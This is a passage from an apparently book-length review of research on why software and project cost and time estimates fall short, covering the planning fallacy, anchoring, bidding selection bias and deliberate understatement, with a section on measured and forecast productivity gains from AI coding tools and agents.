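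An experiment by Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken at that company suggests that detailed lists make omissions more likely. Twenty employees individually estimated a project that had actually taken about 2,400 hours, and all twenty estimates were too low. The software developers knew the technical work best, but their median estimate was the lowest, at 660 hours. The median was 960 hours for the project managers, 1,260 for the user interface designers and 1,550 for the managers who dealt with customers. The developers had broken the work down in much more detail than the designers and customer managers. The researchers suggest that people who think of the project as a whole, or compare it with similar ones, automatically include activities that a detailed list leaves out. Other explanations are possible, because the experiment used a single project and only five people in each role.

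Some planners estimate the extra work as a percentage of programming time, so an error in the programming estimate can carry over to the extra work. In another of Jørgensen's examples, ten programming tasks most likely take 10 hours each, and five supporting activities, such as administration and system testing, each most likely add 20% of the programming time. Adding these values gives 200 hours. Using means instead, to account for skew, raises the total to 251 hours. But if the programming runs over, so does the work that depends on it. When Jørgensen includes that link, the mean rises to 288 hours.

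### Errors that addition cannot explain

If estimators give the mean for each item rather than the likely value, and their list is complete, their totals should be about right on average over many projects. If the totals are still too low, the estimators have misjudged the work. Adding up likely values also can't explain a low estimate that someone gave for a whole project without adding up its parts.

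Many of the estimates people call "most likely" are also probably too low before anyone adds them together. Jørgensen reports that developers typically give the same estimate whether asked for the most likely effort or the effort if nothing goes wrong. For skewed work, the second figure should be lower than the first.

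## How the planning fallacy and anchoring lower estimates

Developers who give the same figure for the most likely effort as for the effort if nothing goes wrong are probably imagining the work going to plan. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this kind of error the planning fallacy. They had noticed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long their projects will take, despite long experience of missing their own schedules. People who commit the fallacy expect their current project to go to plan even though they know similar ones ran late.

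### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about the outcomes of similar cases. A publisher predicting the sales of a new novel has singular information about its author, style and plot, and distributional information about how novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. Researchers now use "the inside view" to mean forecasting from the details of a project, and "the outside view" to mean forecasting from the results of similar projects.

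The inside view tends to give low estimates because a plan can go wrong in many ways. Builders finish on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but with ten independent problems that each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 40%. People have little intuitive feel for how small chances combine. Some planners add an allowance for slippage, but Kahneman and Tversky thought these allowances were rarely large enough. The original figure acts as an anchor, because planners start from it and adjust too little.

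The better people know a project, the more unusual it seems, and the more likely they are to ignore similar cases. The wording of the question also affects whether they consider those cases. Asking what a new product will cost leads people to add up the costs of its components, whereas asking by what percentage it will exceed its budget reminds them of past overruns.

In 1977 there was little direct evidence about planning. Kahneman and Tversky cited a 1970 study by Kidd, in which engineers underestimated how long repairs to power stations would take. They also pointed out that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation. They compared these errors to visual illusions, which still look convincing to people who know about them.

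### Five studies of students

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found so little research on the subject that they ran five studies of their own, all with psychology students. The first four compared the students' predictions with the time they took to finish:

| Study and task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
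| 1. Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| 2. Academic task | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| 2. Personal task, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| 3. School project | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| 4. Computer assignment, no reminder of the past | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| 4. Same assignment, after recalling past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| 4. Same assignment, after linking past work to it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

The averages in the first three studies leave out work that students hadn't finished when the researchers stopped checking, so the real delays were longer.

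The thesis study covered 37 students in their final semester. They took 1.6 times as long as they had predicted, and four had still not finished two semesters later. The students had also estimated how long they would take if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Those estimates averaged 48.6 days, a week less than the students actually took, and only about half of them finished by their own worst-case date.

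The predictions still correlated with the actual times at 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so students who expected to take longer generally did. A supervisor could have used the predictions to guess who would finish first, and made them more realistic by adding about 60% to each.

Skew in the completion times could explain part of the delay. Many students finished within five or ten days of their prediction, and a few finished very late. If completion times were lognormal with a σ of 0.53 and every student had correctly predicted the most likely date, about 30% would have finished on time, as actually happened, and the average overrun ratio would have been about 1.5. But skew can't explain why half of the students missed their worst-case dates, because students who judged those dates well would rarely have missed them.

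The students seem to have believed their predictions. In the second study, 104 students each chose tasks they intended to finish within a week. On average, they were 74% sure they would finish their academic task by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. Almost half of all the tasks were unfinished at the end of the week.

In the third study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts concerned plans for doing the work, such as going to their parents' house to type it up. Only 3% concerned problems that might come up, and 1% concerned past problems. This fits the idea that people take the inside view, but it doesn't show that the inside view caused the errors, because students who mentioned their past experience were not significantly more likely to finish on time. Few students mentioned it, so this was a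 weak test.

The fourth study was better because the researchers controlled what students thought about. They gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments and were told to keep this in mind, but they were almost as optimistic as the first group. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual habits, and described a plausible way that could happen. On average, this group's predictions were almost exactly right.

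Individual predictions did not become more accurate. The typical error was about 1.9 days in all three groups, because the extra questions made some students too pessimistic while others were still too optimistic. The change would still be useful to a company with many projects, since errors in opposite directions cancel in the total, but it would not help a manager who needs to know whether one particular project will be late. It is also unclear which part of the exercise worked. Describing any unfavourable scenario might have had the same effect, and no group did only that.

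The fifth study asked another 123 students to predict when the first group from the fourth study would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, although the students had expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. Observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems. Even those who had seen only the other student's plans, and nothing about past assignments, predicted 8.0 days. The observers were too pessimistic instead of too optimistic, and their predictions were no more accurate. Their typical error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the students, a difference that could be due to chance.

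### Other explanations for the students' optimism

Students may give early dates to make a good impression. To test this, Buehler and colleagues told half of the students in the second study that their predictions would be checked against the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the others. But both groups had to give their predictions to a researcher, and a later experiment found no optimistic bias when people predicted anonymously. If that result is reliable, people in a planning meeting may announce earlier dates than they would write down in private.

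Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed that people do use past experience to make predictions, but remember earlier tasks as shorter than they were, so their predictions are too low. If so, reminding people of the past will not help much, but written records should.

The fourth study doesn't settle the question, because its students recalled when they finished assignments, whereas Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie were concerned with how long a task takes. The students remembered usually finishing about 1.3 days before the deadline. They finished this assignment 2.7 days before a one-week deadline and 4.9 days before a two-week deadline, so predictions based on memory would have been too pessimistic.

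In all five studies, Buehler and colleagues measured the day on which students finished, not the hours they worked. A student who finishes a one-hour tutorial a day late has usually spent the extra day on other things. The results are therefore better evidence about late delivery than about effort, which limits what they can show about software costs. A late project does cost more, however, if the company pays the whole team until it is finished.

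The planning fallacy might simply be what happens with long tasks, because people tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones (Vierordt's law). This is hard to test because the result depends on how researchers sort the tasks. If they sort by actual time, the longest tasks will include many that ran over, so long tasks will look underestimated even if the estimates have no overall bias. Sorted by estimate, the CESAW records of software tasks show the opposite pattern, with only the very shortest tasks typically running over.

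Buehler, summarizing later research for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes the planning fallacy as remarkably robust. Researchers have found it in household chores and subway construction, in different cultures, and in groups as well as individuals. Conscientious people finish well before procrastinators, but both typically underestimate how long they will take. Buehler has worked on the subject for decades and is not a neutral judge, but the breadth of the evidence makes it unlikely that the original results were peculiar to Canadian students.

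### Anchors in software estimates

Software estimators often hear a figure before they make their own estimate. A client mentions a budget, or a colleague remembers how little the old system cost. In laboratory experiments, these figures strongly affect estimates even when they have no bearing on the work. Calling a job "small" could have a similar effect without any number, although a client who uses that word may in fact want something simple.

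Jørgensen and Grimstad tested whether the effects were as strong in ordinary business. According to Aranda (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, they paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. The companies randomly received either the original specifications or altered versions. One alteration shortened the text without changing its content. Another added that the system to be replaced had taken little effort to build. A third added that the client had unrealistic hopes of a low cost, and a fourth required the companies to do the work within a short period starting a few months later.

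The effects were much smaller than in the laboratory. The altered text seemed to influence the estimates in most cases, but often too little to rule out chance. With only 46 companies, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so anchoring may still matter in practice. Aranda, who had found a stronger effect in a similar laboratory experiment, emphasises Jørgensen and Grimstad's conclusion that researchers can show a bias exists in a laboratory but need a field study to measure its importance.

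The experiment may also have understated the pressure on real suppliers, because Jørgensen and Grimstad paid the companies for estimates, not finished software. A supplier trying to win a contract has another reason to move towards the client's figure, and may do so deliberately.

*Software development estimation biases* (Aranda, 2012) describes three further experiments, for which the same researchers hired 374 developers from outsourcing companies. They compared the developers by factors including nationality, experience, skill, education, sex and role. They found bias in most of these comparisons, but no strong, systematic differences between countries or between Eastern Europe and Asia.

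Developers who attached more importance to relationships and social context were more easily biased and gave lower estimates. Jørgensen and Grimstad suggest that such people look harder for indirect messages, have more trouble ignoring irrelevant details and care more about giving a welcome answer. An anchor may therefore work partly as a hint about what the client wants to hear. Aranda recommends keeping anchors away from estimators as far as possible. For example, a manager could tell developers the client's budget only after they have given their estimate.

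### Whether professionals show the same bias

Typical professional estimates are often not optimistic, as in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' records of IT projects and the CESAW records of single tasks. An organisation's internal estimates may be more realistic than those it gives to clients, but neither set of records can confirm this because neither compares the two kinds of estimate for the same work.

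In *Reasons for Software Effort Estimation Error*, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2004) compared estimates with results for 68 small client projects at a Norwegian company that built websites and online shops. Half of the projects took 45 hours or less. The estimates were off by an average of 28% of the actual effort, and the average underestimate was 8%. Most estimates seem to have included a contingency buffer, so the underlying judgement of the most likely effort was probably more optimistic than the 8% suggests.

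Project managers were more optimistic than developers. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the projects and included each estimator's view of their own past accuracy. Among people who thought their usual error was below 20%, the model predicts that managers underestimate by 10% and developers overestimate by 12%. Among people who thought their usual error was larger, it predicts underestimates of 33% for managers and 11% for developers. These are rough averages, because the model explained just 11% of the variation between projects.

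Estimators who did not take part in a project also tended to be more optimistic about it than those who did. In Buehler and colleagues' fifth study, however, the outsiders were too pessimistic. This may be because the student observers gained nothing from predicting an early date, whereas the company's estimators were usually planning client projects or preparing bids. An outsider's estimate is probably a useful check on optimism only if the outsider has nothing to gain from the project's approval.

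### How people explain past errors

The way people explain their past errors makes it difficult for them to learn from those errors and correct their optimism. In their third study, Buehler and colleagues asked students to explain why they had once finished a project late, and why a friend had. Independent raters judged the students' reasons for their own lateness to be more temporary and more specific to that one project than their reasons for the friend's. A student who blames a computer breakdown for a late essay has no reason to expect the next essay to be late.

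Estimators at the Norwegian company likewise usually blamed inaccurate estimates on things outside their control, such as unexpected events, and credited accurate ones to their own skill or to having included a large buffer. One who had overestimated a project by 26% considered the estimate accurate and credited strict project management and competent developers. People generally treated an overestimate as an error only when it exceeded about 40%.

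Hardly anyone mentioned pressure from clients in the written project reports, but in informal conversations some developers gave the researchers the impression that clients' unrealistic hopes of a low cost had contributed to many overruns. A company that relies on written reviews could miss that cause.

The researchers also interviewed eight managers, all of whom described causes as if they always led to overruns. A manager might say that a poor specification leads to unplanned rework, when it only makes rework more likely. Such explanations are a poor basis for learning, because some projects with poor specifications turn out well.

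Each explanation may be true. The computer did break down, and the client did change the specification. But people mistakenly leave such problems out of the next estimate because the same one is unlikely to happen again, even though a different one probably will.

### Forecasts of how much time AI tools save

Developers who use AI coding tools also have to estimate how much time the tools will save. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such forecasts with measured times in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they regularly contributed to. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, but tasks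 took 19% longer when they could use it.

The developers didn't notice the slowdown and still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster (*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). Without measured times, they would have taken that wrong belief into their next estimate.

People can also underestimate the benefit. The same paper describes a trial in which freelance programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, completed a short, self-contained task 56% faster than those without it, but thought they had gained only about 35%. In METR's trial, by contrast, developers were changing large programs they already knew well.

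The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and is out of date for planning today. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and AI reduced their task time by an estimated 18% (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase). For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4% (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

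METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and AI would probably have helped a lot with those tasks. Some also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to record.

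For a job that would take 1,000 hours without AI, the original forecast of a 24% saving gives 760 hours. METR's two later estimates give 820 and 960 hours. Their confidence intervals together run from 620 to 1,090 hours, so a planner who relied on these figures alone could not be sure that AI would save any time.

The developers' forecasts, like the students' forecasts for their theses, were unreliable as absolute figures but partly useful for telling cases apart. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

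Self-reported gains in 2026 are much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question, perhaps because people use AI for many tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. It could see public results from two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. A manager who divides every estimate by three because developers say they are three times as fast will probably set the new estimates too low.

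Any measured saving also goes out of date as the models improve. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. All of the participants used AI, so the result shows how much one model improved on the other, not how much time either saves over working without AI.

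AI agents, by contrast, mostly overestimate how long they will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were too high. On average, the agent running GPT-5.6 Sol forecast about three times its actual running time, and those running Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra forecast 1.3 and 1.4 times theirs. Individual forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, so a planner would do better to use logged running times from similar tasks. The forecasts also leave out the time people spend checking the agents' work.

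## How competition and incentives favour low estimates

Projects can overrun on average even if the people estimating them are unbiased. When a customer asks several suppliers for a price, some estimate too high and others too low, and the customer is more likely to hire one whose estimate is too low. Overestimates that lose the bid never become projects, so nobody finds out how wrong they were. In bidding, this selection bias is called the winner's curse. People may also understate costs on purpose, because a project that looks cheap is easier to get approved.

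### Five bidders for one job

Suppose five suppliers estimate a job that will cost 100 whoever does it. Their estimates are right on average but have a standard error of 20, so about two-thirds fall between 80 and 120. Suppose also that each supplier bids its estimate and the customer takes the lowest bid.

The lowest of five such bids averages about 77. The job still costs 100, so over many jobs the winners spend about 30% more than they estimated. All five estimates exceed 100 in only one job in 32, so the winner underestimates the cost 97% of the time.

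More bidders or less certain estimates make the overrun larger:

| Bidders | Lowest estimate (standard error 10) | Overrun | Lowest estimate (standard error 20) | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 94 | 6% | 89 | 13% |
| 5 | 88 | 13% | 77 | 30% |
| 10 | 85 | 18% | 69 | 44% |

The economist Richard Thaler (1988) distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse: the winner loses money or, in the milder version, makes a smaller profit than it expected. Neither can happen if all the bidders are rational, because each would allow for the fact that winning is a sign of having estimated too low. If all five suppliers in the example raised their bids by 30%, the winner would break even on average, but a supplier that did so alone would seldom win.

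In auctions, where the highest bid wins, people often fail to make this correction. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit.

Software suppliers may bid more aggressively when competition should make them more cautious. In *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates*, Jørgensen reports from interviews that managers facing many competitors commonly bid as usual or more aggressively. He also describes a simulation in which each supplier expected a 25% profit. With typical uncertainty and optimism, five competent bidders were enough for the lowest bidder to make a substantial loss in several realistic scenarios.

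### How much of a low bid is a real saving

A supplier may also bid low because it really will do the work faster. Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, gives a formula that allows for this:

Expected overrun = (1 − r × spread of actual effort / spread of estimates) × (1 − w)

Here r is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, the spreads are standard deviations, and w is the chosen estimate divided by the average of all estimates. The formula assumes that the suppliers are unbiased on average and that effort follows a normal distribution.

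In his example, the correlation is 0.6, the estimates vary twice as much as the actual effort, and the customer picks a bid at half the average. The overrun is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35% of the average estimate. If the average estimate is 100 hours, the winner has estimated 50 and will need 85, so its overrun ratio is 1.7.

The five bidders above all needed the same effort, so the winner's low estimate reflected no real saving. If half of any difference between estimates reflected real productivity, the winner that estimated 77 would need 88, and its overrun would fall from 30% to 15%. For typical software bidding rounds with five to ten companies, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest that suppliers might add about 15% to their estimates to compensate for the winner's curse, but they stress that other situations need different corrections.

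Suppliers' general optimism adds to the effect of choosing a low bid. In *Den gode kunden* (Norwegian for "the good customer"), Jørgensen and Grimstad (2014) give the example of a customer who picks a bid 40% below the middle one, from suppliers whose estimates are generally 20% too low. With a correlation of 0.7 and equal spreads, selection adds 12 percentage points to those 20, for an expected overrun of 32%. In this example, general optimism adds more to the overrun than selection does, even though the customer chose a very low bid.

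### Evidence from software bidding

In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, Jørgensen (2013) tested the idea with software professionals. According to his slides for *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)*, twenty developers each estimated and then completed the same five tasks. Because every developer did the work, the experiment also measured the outcomes of high estimates, which a customer would normally have rejected. Lower estimates carried a higher risk of an overrun. Jørgensen concluded from the model and the experiment that selection could explain much of the overrun in software projects.

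He also looked at field evidence, which was consistent with a substantial effect but had other possible explanations. When he gave software suppliers a scenario involving selection bias, few showed much awareness of the bias.

In one field study, Jørgensen and a colleague invited 35 companies to bid for the same system and hired four of them to build it. They chose one mainly for its low price, two for both price and competence, and one mainly for its competence. Jørgensen reports that the three chosen at least partly for price overran by between 130% and 174%, and the one chosen for competence by only 15%. But that company had charged more than seven times as much as the cheapest. The companies' actual effort differed by a factor of about six. The cheapest suppliers needed more supervision from the customer, and when Jørgensen and Grimstad adjusted for this, the factor fell to about three.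 A customer who accepts a low bid can therefore pay less even after a large overrun, although the company chosen mainly for its price also delivered the poorest software.

Inexperience seems to have caused some of the low bids. Companies with documented experience of similar projects bid about 60% more than those without it, and companies that had taken part in a preliminary study of the system bid about 70% more than those that hadn't. Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl (2019) similarly found that, among 104 developers, the least skilled gave the lowest and most over-optimistic estimates for the larger tasks.

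But a low bid isn't always a bad sign. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe another study, in which researchers hired several companies to build the same system. The company whose time estimate was only 18% of the median turned out to be the most competent. It finished on time, within its estimated hours and with good quality, which greatly surprised the researchers. Customers have trouble telling such a company from one that has misunderstood the job.

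Underestimation is concentrated where suppliers compete on price. Jørgensen's 2014 review of the evidence found no tendency to underestimate in less competitive settings such as in-house development, and perhaps even a tendency to overestimate. He considers customers' focus on low prices a major reason for overruns. But competition is not the only difference between in-house and contracted projects, since an in-house team can more easily cut features to meet its estimate. Jørgensen's finding is also hard to reconcile with the IT records described earlier, in which the cost estimates in internal business cases were far too low on average, though mainly because of a few extreme overruns.

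*Being Less Wrong* (Pike, 2015) describes the same pattern at Steamclock, a software studio. Its projects went over budget more often when the customer had compared suppliers on price, while projects that came through referrals tended to go smoothly.

Negotiation can push estimates down further. Jørgensen asked 30 outsourcing companies to bid on a full and a reduced version of the same specification. Companies that priced the full version first then bid 27% less for the reduced version than companies that started with the reduced version.

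A supplier that bids too low on a fixed-price project can avoid bearing the full cost of its mistake by lowering quality to save work, because customers rarely manage to specify software completely. Jørgensen examined 111,487 small projects from an online marketplace, each with at least two bidders and a price of $100 or more. Among suppliers with the same measured skill, projects failed 9% more often when the customer chose a bid 25% below the average. Skill was measured from customers' ratings, so some of the difference may still be due to skill that the ratings missed.

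### Selection among 461 transport projects

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, show that the effect also arises without bidding, when a government chooses which projects to build.

In their model, every proposed project has a true payoff that nobody can observe in advance. Planners see only a prediction, which is the true payoff distorted by random error. The predictions are right on average over all proposals. A higher prediction makes approval more likely but needn't decide it, since politics or other considerations can play a part. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove four results from these assumptions:

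- The approved projects have lower payoffs on average than planners predicted.
- A stricter approval threshold makes this disappointment larger.
- If the random error simply adds to the true payoff, the overestimate is largest for the approved projects with the lowest true payoffs.
- If better projects tend to get better predictions, approved projects are still better on average than the full set of proposals, and a stricter threshold raises their average payoff.

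The second result occurs because a project needs a larger error in its favour to pass a higher threshold. It is surprising because a government that has suffered many overruns might respond by demanding a higher expected return.

To see how large the bias could be, they used 461 road and rail projects proposed for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the highest resulting ratios of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, or roughly 30%, produced an average cost overrun of about 15% among the chosen projects. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the average overrun was about 30%.

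Tougher competition increased the bias. When the researchers enlarged the pool tenfold by copying it, set the standard deviation at 0.4 and selected only a tenth of the projects, the cost estimates for those selected were almost 40% too low. The bias was also larger when the projects were more alike, because random error then had more influence on which ones ranked highest. Even so, choosing by estimated benefits and costs gave much better results than choosing at random.

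Published studies of transport projects report average overruns of 0% to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of the usual size. The simulation doesn't show whether it did, because that depends on how noisy real estimates are before selection, and the Swedish data don't include that.

### The case for deliberate understatement

Eliasson and Fosgerau were replying to *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), in which Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl concluded that the best explanation for overruns was strategic misrepresentation, or lying. The 2002 paper compared actual construction costs with the estimates available at the time of the decision to build, for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the estimates in 86% of the projects. The average overrun was 28% across all projects, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

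The researchers settled on economic and political motives by ruling out other explanations. Honest technical mistakes should make estimates too high about as often as too low, and they should shrink as methods improve, but the researchers found no improvement over 70 years. Optimism could explain why estimates ran low, but they thought it implausible that a whole profession would fail to learn from experience for so long. Engineers and construction firms earn money when a project goes ahead, and American cities compete for limited federal transit grants.

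Selection bias undermines the argument about honest mistakes, because errors that average zero over all proposals don't average zero over the approved ones. It also explains why experience might not help, since overruns will continue as long as estimates remain just as uncertain and low ones keep winning approval. The argument against optimism as an explanation is weak too, because estimators readily blame each overrun on bad luck.

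Martin Wachs gathered more direct evidence by interviewing officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects. In case after case, they told him they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated costs and raised its passenger forecasts to please a local politician. The interviews show that deliberate understatement happens, but Wachs studied few projects and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that they have not conclusively proved that lying is the main cause of low estimates.

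Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen quote another planner as saying that planners often know the real costs, and that politicians and private firms know "that high costs reduce the chances of national funding".

Some promoters may believe their own figures. A comment in Access Magazine (2016) objects that calling everyone a liar trivialises the problem, because people who are convinced of a project's merits can subconsciously arrive at the numbers it needs. The 1987 investor prospectus for the Channel Tunnel described 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, and the tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues treat this as deception, but the directors may have sincerely expected things to go to plan.

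Flyvbjerg later took a broader view. A passage in Conversable Economist's *infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) attributes underestimation to overconfidence and the planning fallacy as well as strategic misrepresentation.

Surveys of IT professionals have produced conflicting results on how common it is to lie about estimates. In one that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, 66% said they had lied in connection with cost or time estimates, and the most common belief was that lying occurred in at least half of all projects. In another, respondents said that distortion was rare but that managers often demanded estimates that were too low without suggesting how to reduce the work. Both samples were fairly small, and the respondents may have had different ideas of what counts as a lie.

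### How to tell the causes apart

Records of finished projects don't distinguish between the three causes, because all three produce the same pattern. To explain the gap between roads and rail, for example, Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that road agencies have less reason to understate costs because they often get their money by formula instead of competing for it. But less competition also means less selection for low estimates, which could explain the same gap.

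A report on 31 large Norwegian road projects has the same ambiguity. On average, the projects cost as much as their start-up budgets, but 53% more than the early estimates on which parliament had based its decisions. The early estimates may have been deliberately low, or parliament may have approved the projects whose estimates happened to be too low. The plans may also have grown after those estimates were made.

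To separate the effects of optimism, deliberate understatement and selection, a researcher would need four things for each proposal: the cost the estimator privately expected, the estimate submitted, whether the proposal was approved, and the actual cost of the work. Suppose the proposals would cost 100 on average, and the estimators privately expect an average of 92 but submit an average of 85. The approved proposals have an average estimate of 75 but still cost 100 on average. Optimism then accounts for 8 points of the 25-point shortfall, deliberate understatement for 7, and selection for 10.

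Even that division would be too simple. *Decision System Engineering* points out that when bidders differ in bias, selection favours the most biased as well as the unluckiest. If two equally skilled suppliers make estimates with a standard error of 20, and one always quotes 20 less than it believes, that supplier will win 76% of the contracts. Part of what looks like selection in the example above could therefore be a preference for the suppliers that deliberately underquote the most.

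Estimators' private expectations are hard to obtain because people who have lied about a cost have good reasons not to admit it. Collecting anonymous estimates before the official ones would help. It is even harder to find out what rejected proposals would have cost, because nobody builds them. Jørgensen's experiment solved that problem by having every developer complete every task, but the developers could not win a contract by lying.

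Eliasson and Fosgerau offer a test that needs only finished projects. It relies on their result that the overestimate should be largest for approved projects with the lowest true payoffs. Optimism that affected all projects equally would not produce this pattern by itself, but lying could, because promoters of weak projects have the most reason to exaggerate.

None of these studies measures optimism, deception and selection in the same set of projects. In 2002, Flyvbjerg and colleagues called for interviews with many forecasters about their intentions. In 2018, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen still considered the claim that deception is the main cause of low estimates poorly documented, at least for time estimates.

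### Approving projects inside a company

A company that chooses among its own proposals faces the same problem as a customer choosing among bids. Jørgensen notes that selection bias can arise wherever people choose between alternatives by estimated effort or cost. The option that looks best usually turns out worse than it looked, a general effect that decision researchers call the optimizer's curse. It also affects machine learning teams when they train several models and keep the one with the best test score, because some of that score is luck.

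Suppose a company receives many proposals whose true net benefits average zero, with a standard deviation of $20,000. Its estimates of those benefits also have a standard error of $20,000.

| Proposals approved | Average predicted benefit | Average actual benefit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking half | $22,600 | $11,300 | $11,300 |
| Best-looking 16% | $43,100 | $21,600 | $21,600 |

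The stricter rule nearly doubles both the average shortfall and the actual benefit. A manager who judged the rule only by how closely approved projects matched their estimates would wrongly conclude that it had made things worse.

Employees also have reasons to understate costs to their own management. In one study that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite, some software managers deliberately gave low time estimates to make their projects more attractive to the executives who decided on them. The temptation is probably weaker where a team will get its budget anyway, which may be one reason Jørgensen found no general underestimation in in-house work. A company could check its own records by comparing overruns on projects that had to compete for funding with overruns on projects that didn't, although a difference would not show whether the estimates were low by chance or on purpose.

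## Why machine learning work is hard to scope

A company that approves an ordinary software project can usually assume its developers can build the software, even if it costs more than planned. With a machine learning project, nobody may know whether the planned system can be built. A team might aim to catch 95% of scam messages without knowing whether its data make that possible, how many experiments it will take, or whether catching 95% would solve the customer's problem.

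The goal of a machine learning project is often unclear. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations. At 13 of the organisations, the team built the model first and then designed a product around it. Model teams often began with some data and a vague aim, which changed once customers saw what the model could do. Where the product came first, people who knew little about machine learning sometimes made impossible promises. One project manager wanted to claim that a system would never produce a false positive.

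Success can also be hard to define. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary rating scales were inadequate when Google's NotebookLM team wanted to know whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining. According to Stanford HAI, researchers who observed AI projects at a multinational fashion company for four years traced the disappointing results to very early interactions between developers and other staff.

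### What practitioners say about estimating

Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 people, 19 of whom said that uncertainty about the model made it hard to estimate how long the model, and therefore the product, would take. Some teams that ran out of time released models they considered substandard. The interviews were about collaboration in general, so the other 26 did not necessarily find estimating easy. The researchers spoke to few managers and no clients.

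Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, combined 50 interview and survey studies covering more than 4,758 practitioners. Seven of the studies reported that uncertainty made effort and time hard to estimate. Practitioners could not say in advance how long it would take to reach a given accuracy, or whether they could reach it at all. That count probably understates the problem, because many of the studies were about other subjects, such as fairness. It also apparently leaves out the group's own interview study, in which 19 people had raised the problem.

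*Analysis of Software Engineering for Agile Machine Learning Projects* (Singla, Bose and Naik, 2019) uses work records instead of interviews to compare two teams of about 15 people at Samsung's research institute in Bangalore. One team worked on machine learning and the other mainly on conventional analytics software. Both planned their work in two-week sprints and divided it into small units called stories. Estimated and recorded time differed by an average of 18 hours per story for the machine learning team and 3 hours for the other.

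The researchers subtracted the time spent from the estimate, so a positive gap means that the stories took less time than estimated, not more. The machine learning team may have overestimated, or it may not have recorded all its hours. Its gaps also varied more, with a standard deviation of 32 hours against 8, though its stories were larger. The machine learning team carried more work over from one sprint to the next, but the conventional team had more unresolved issues. The study had only one team of each kind, so the differences could reflect how each team kept its records.

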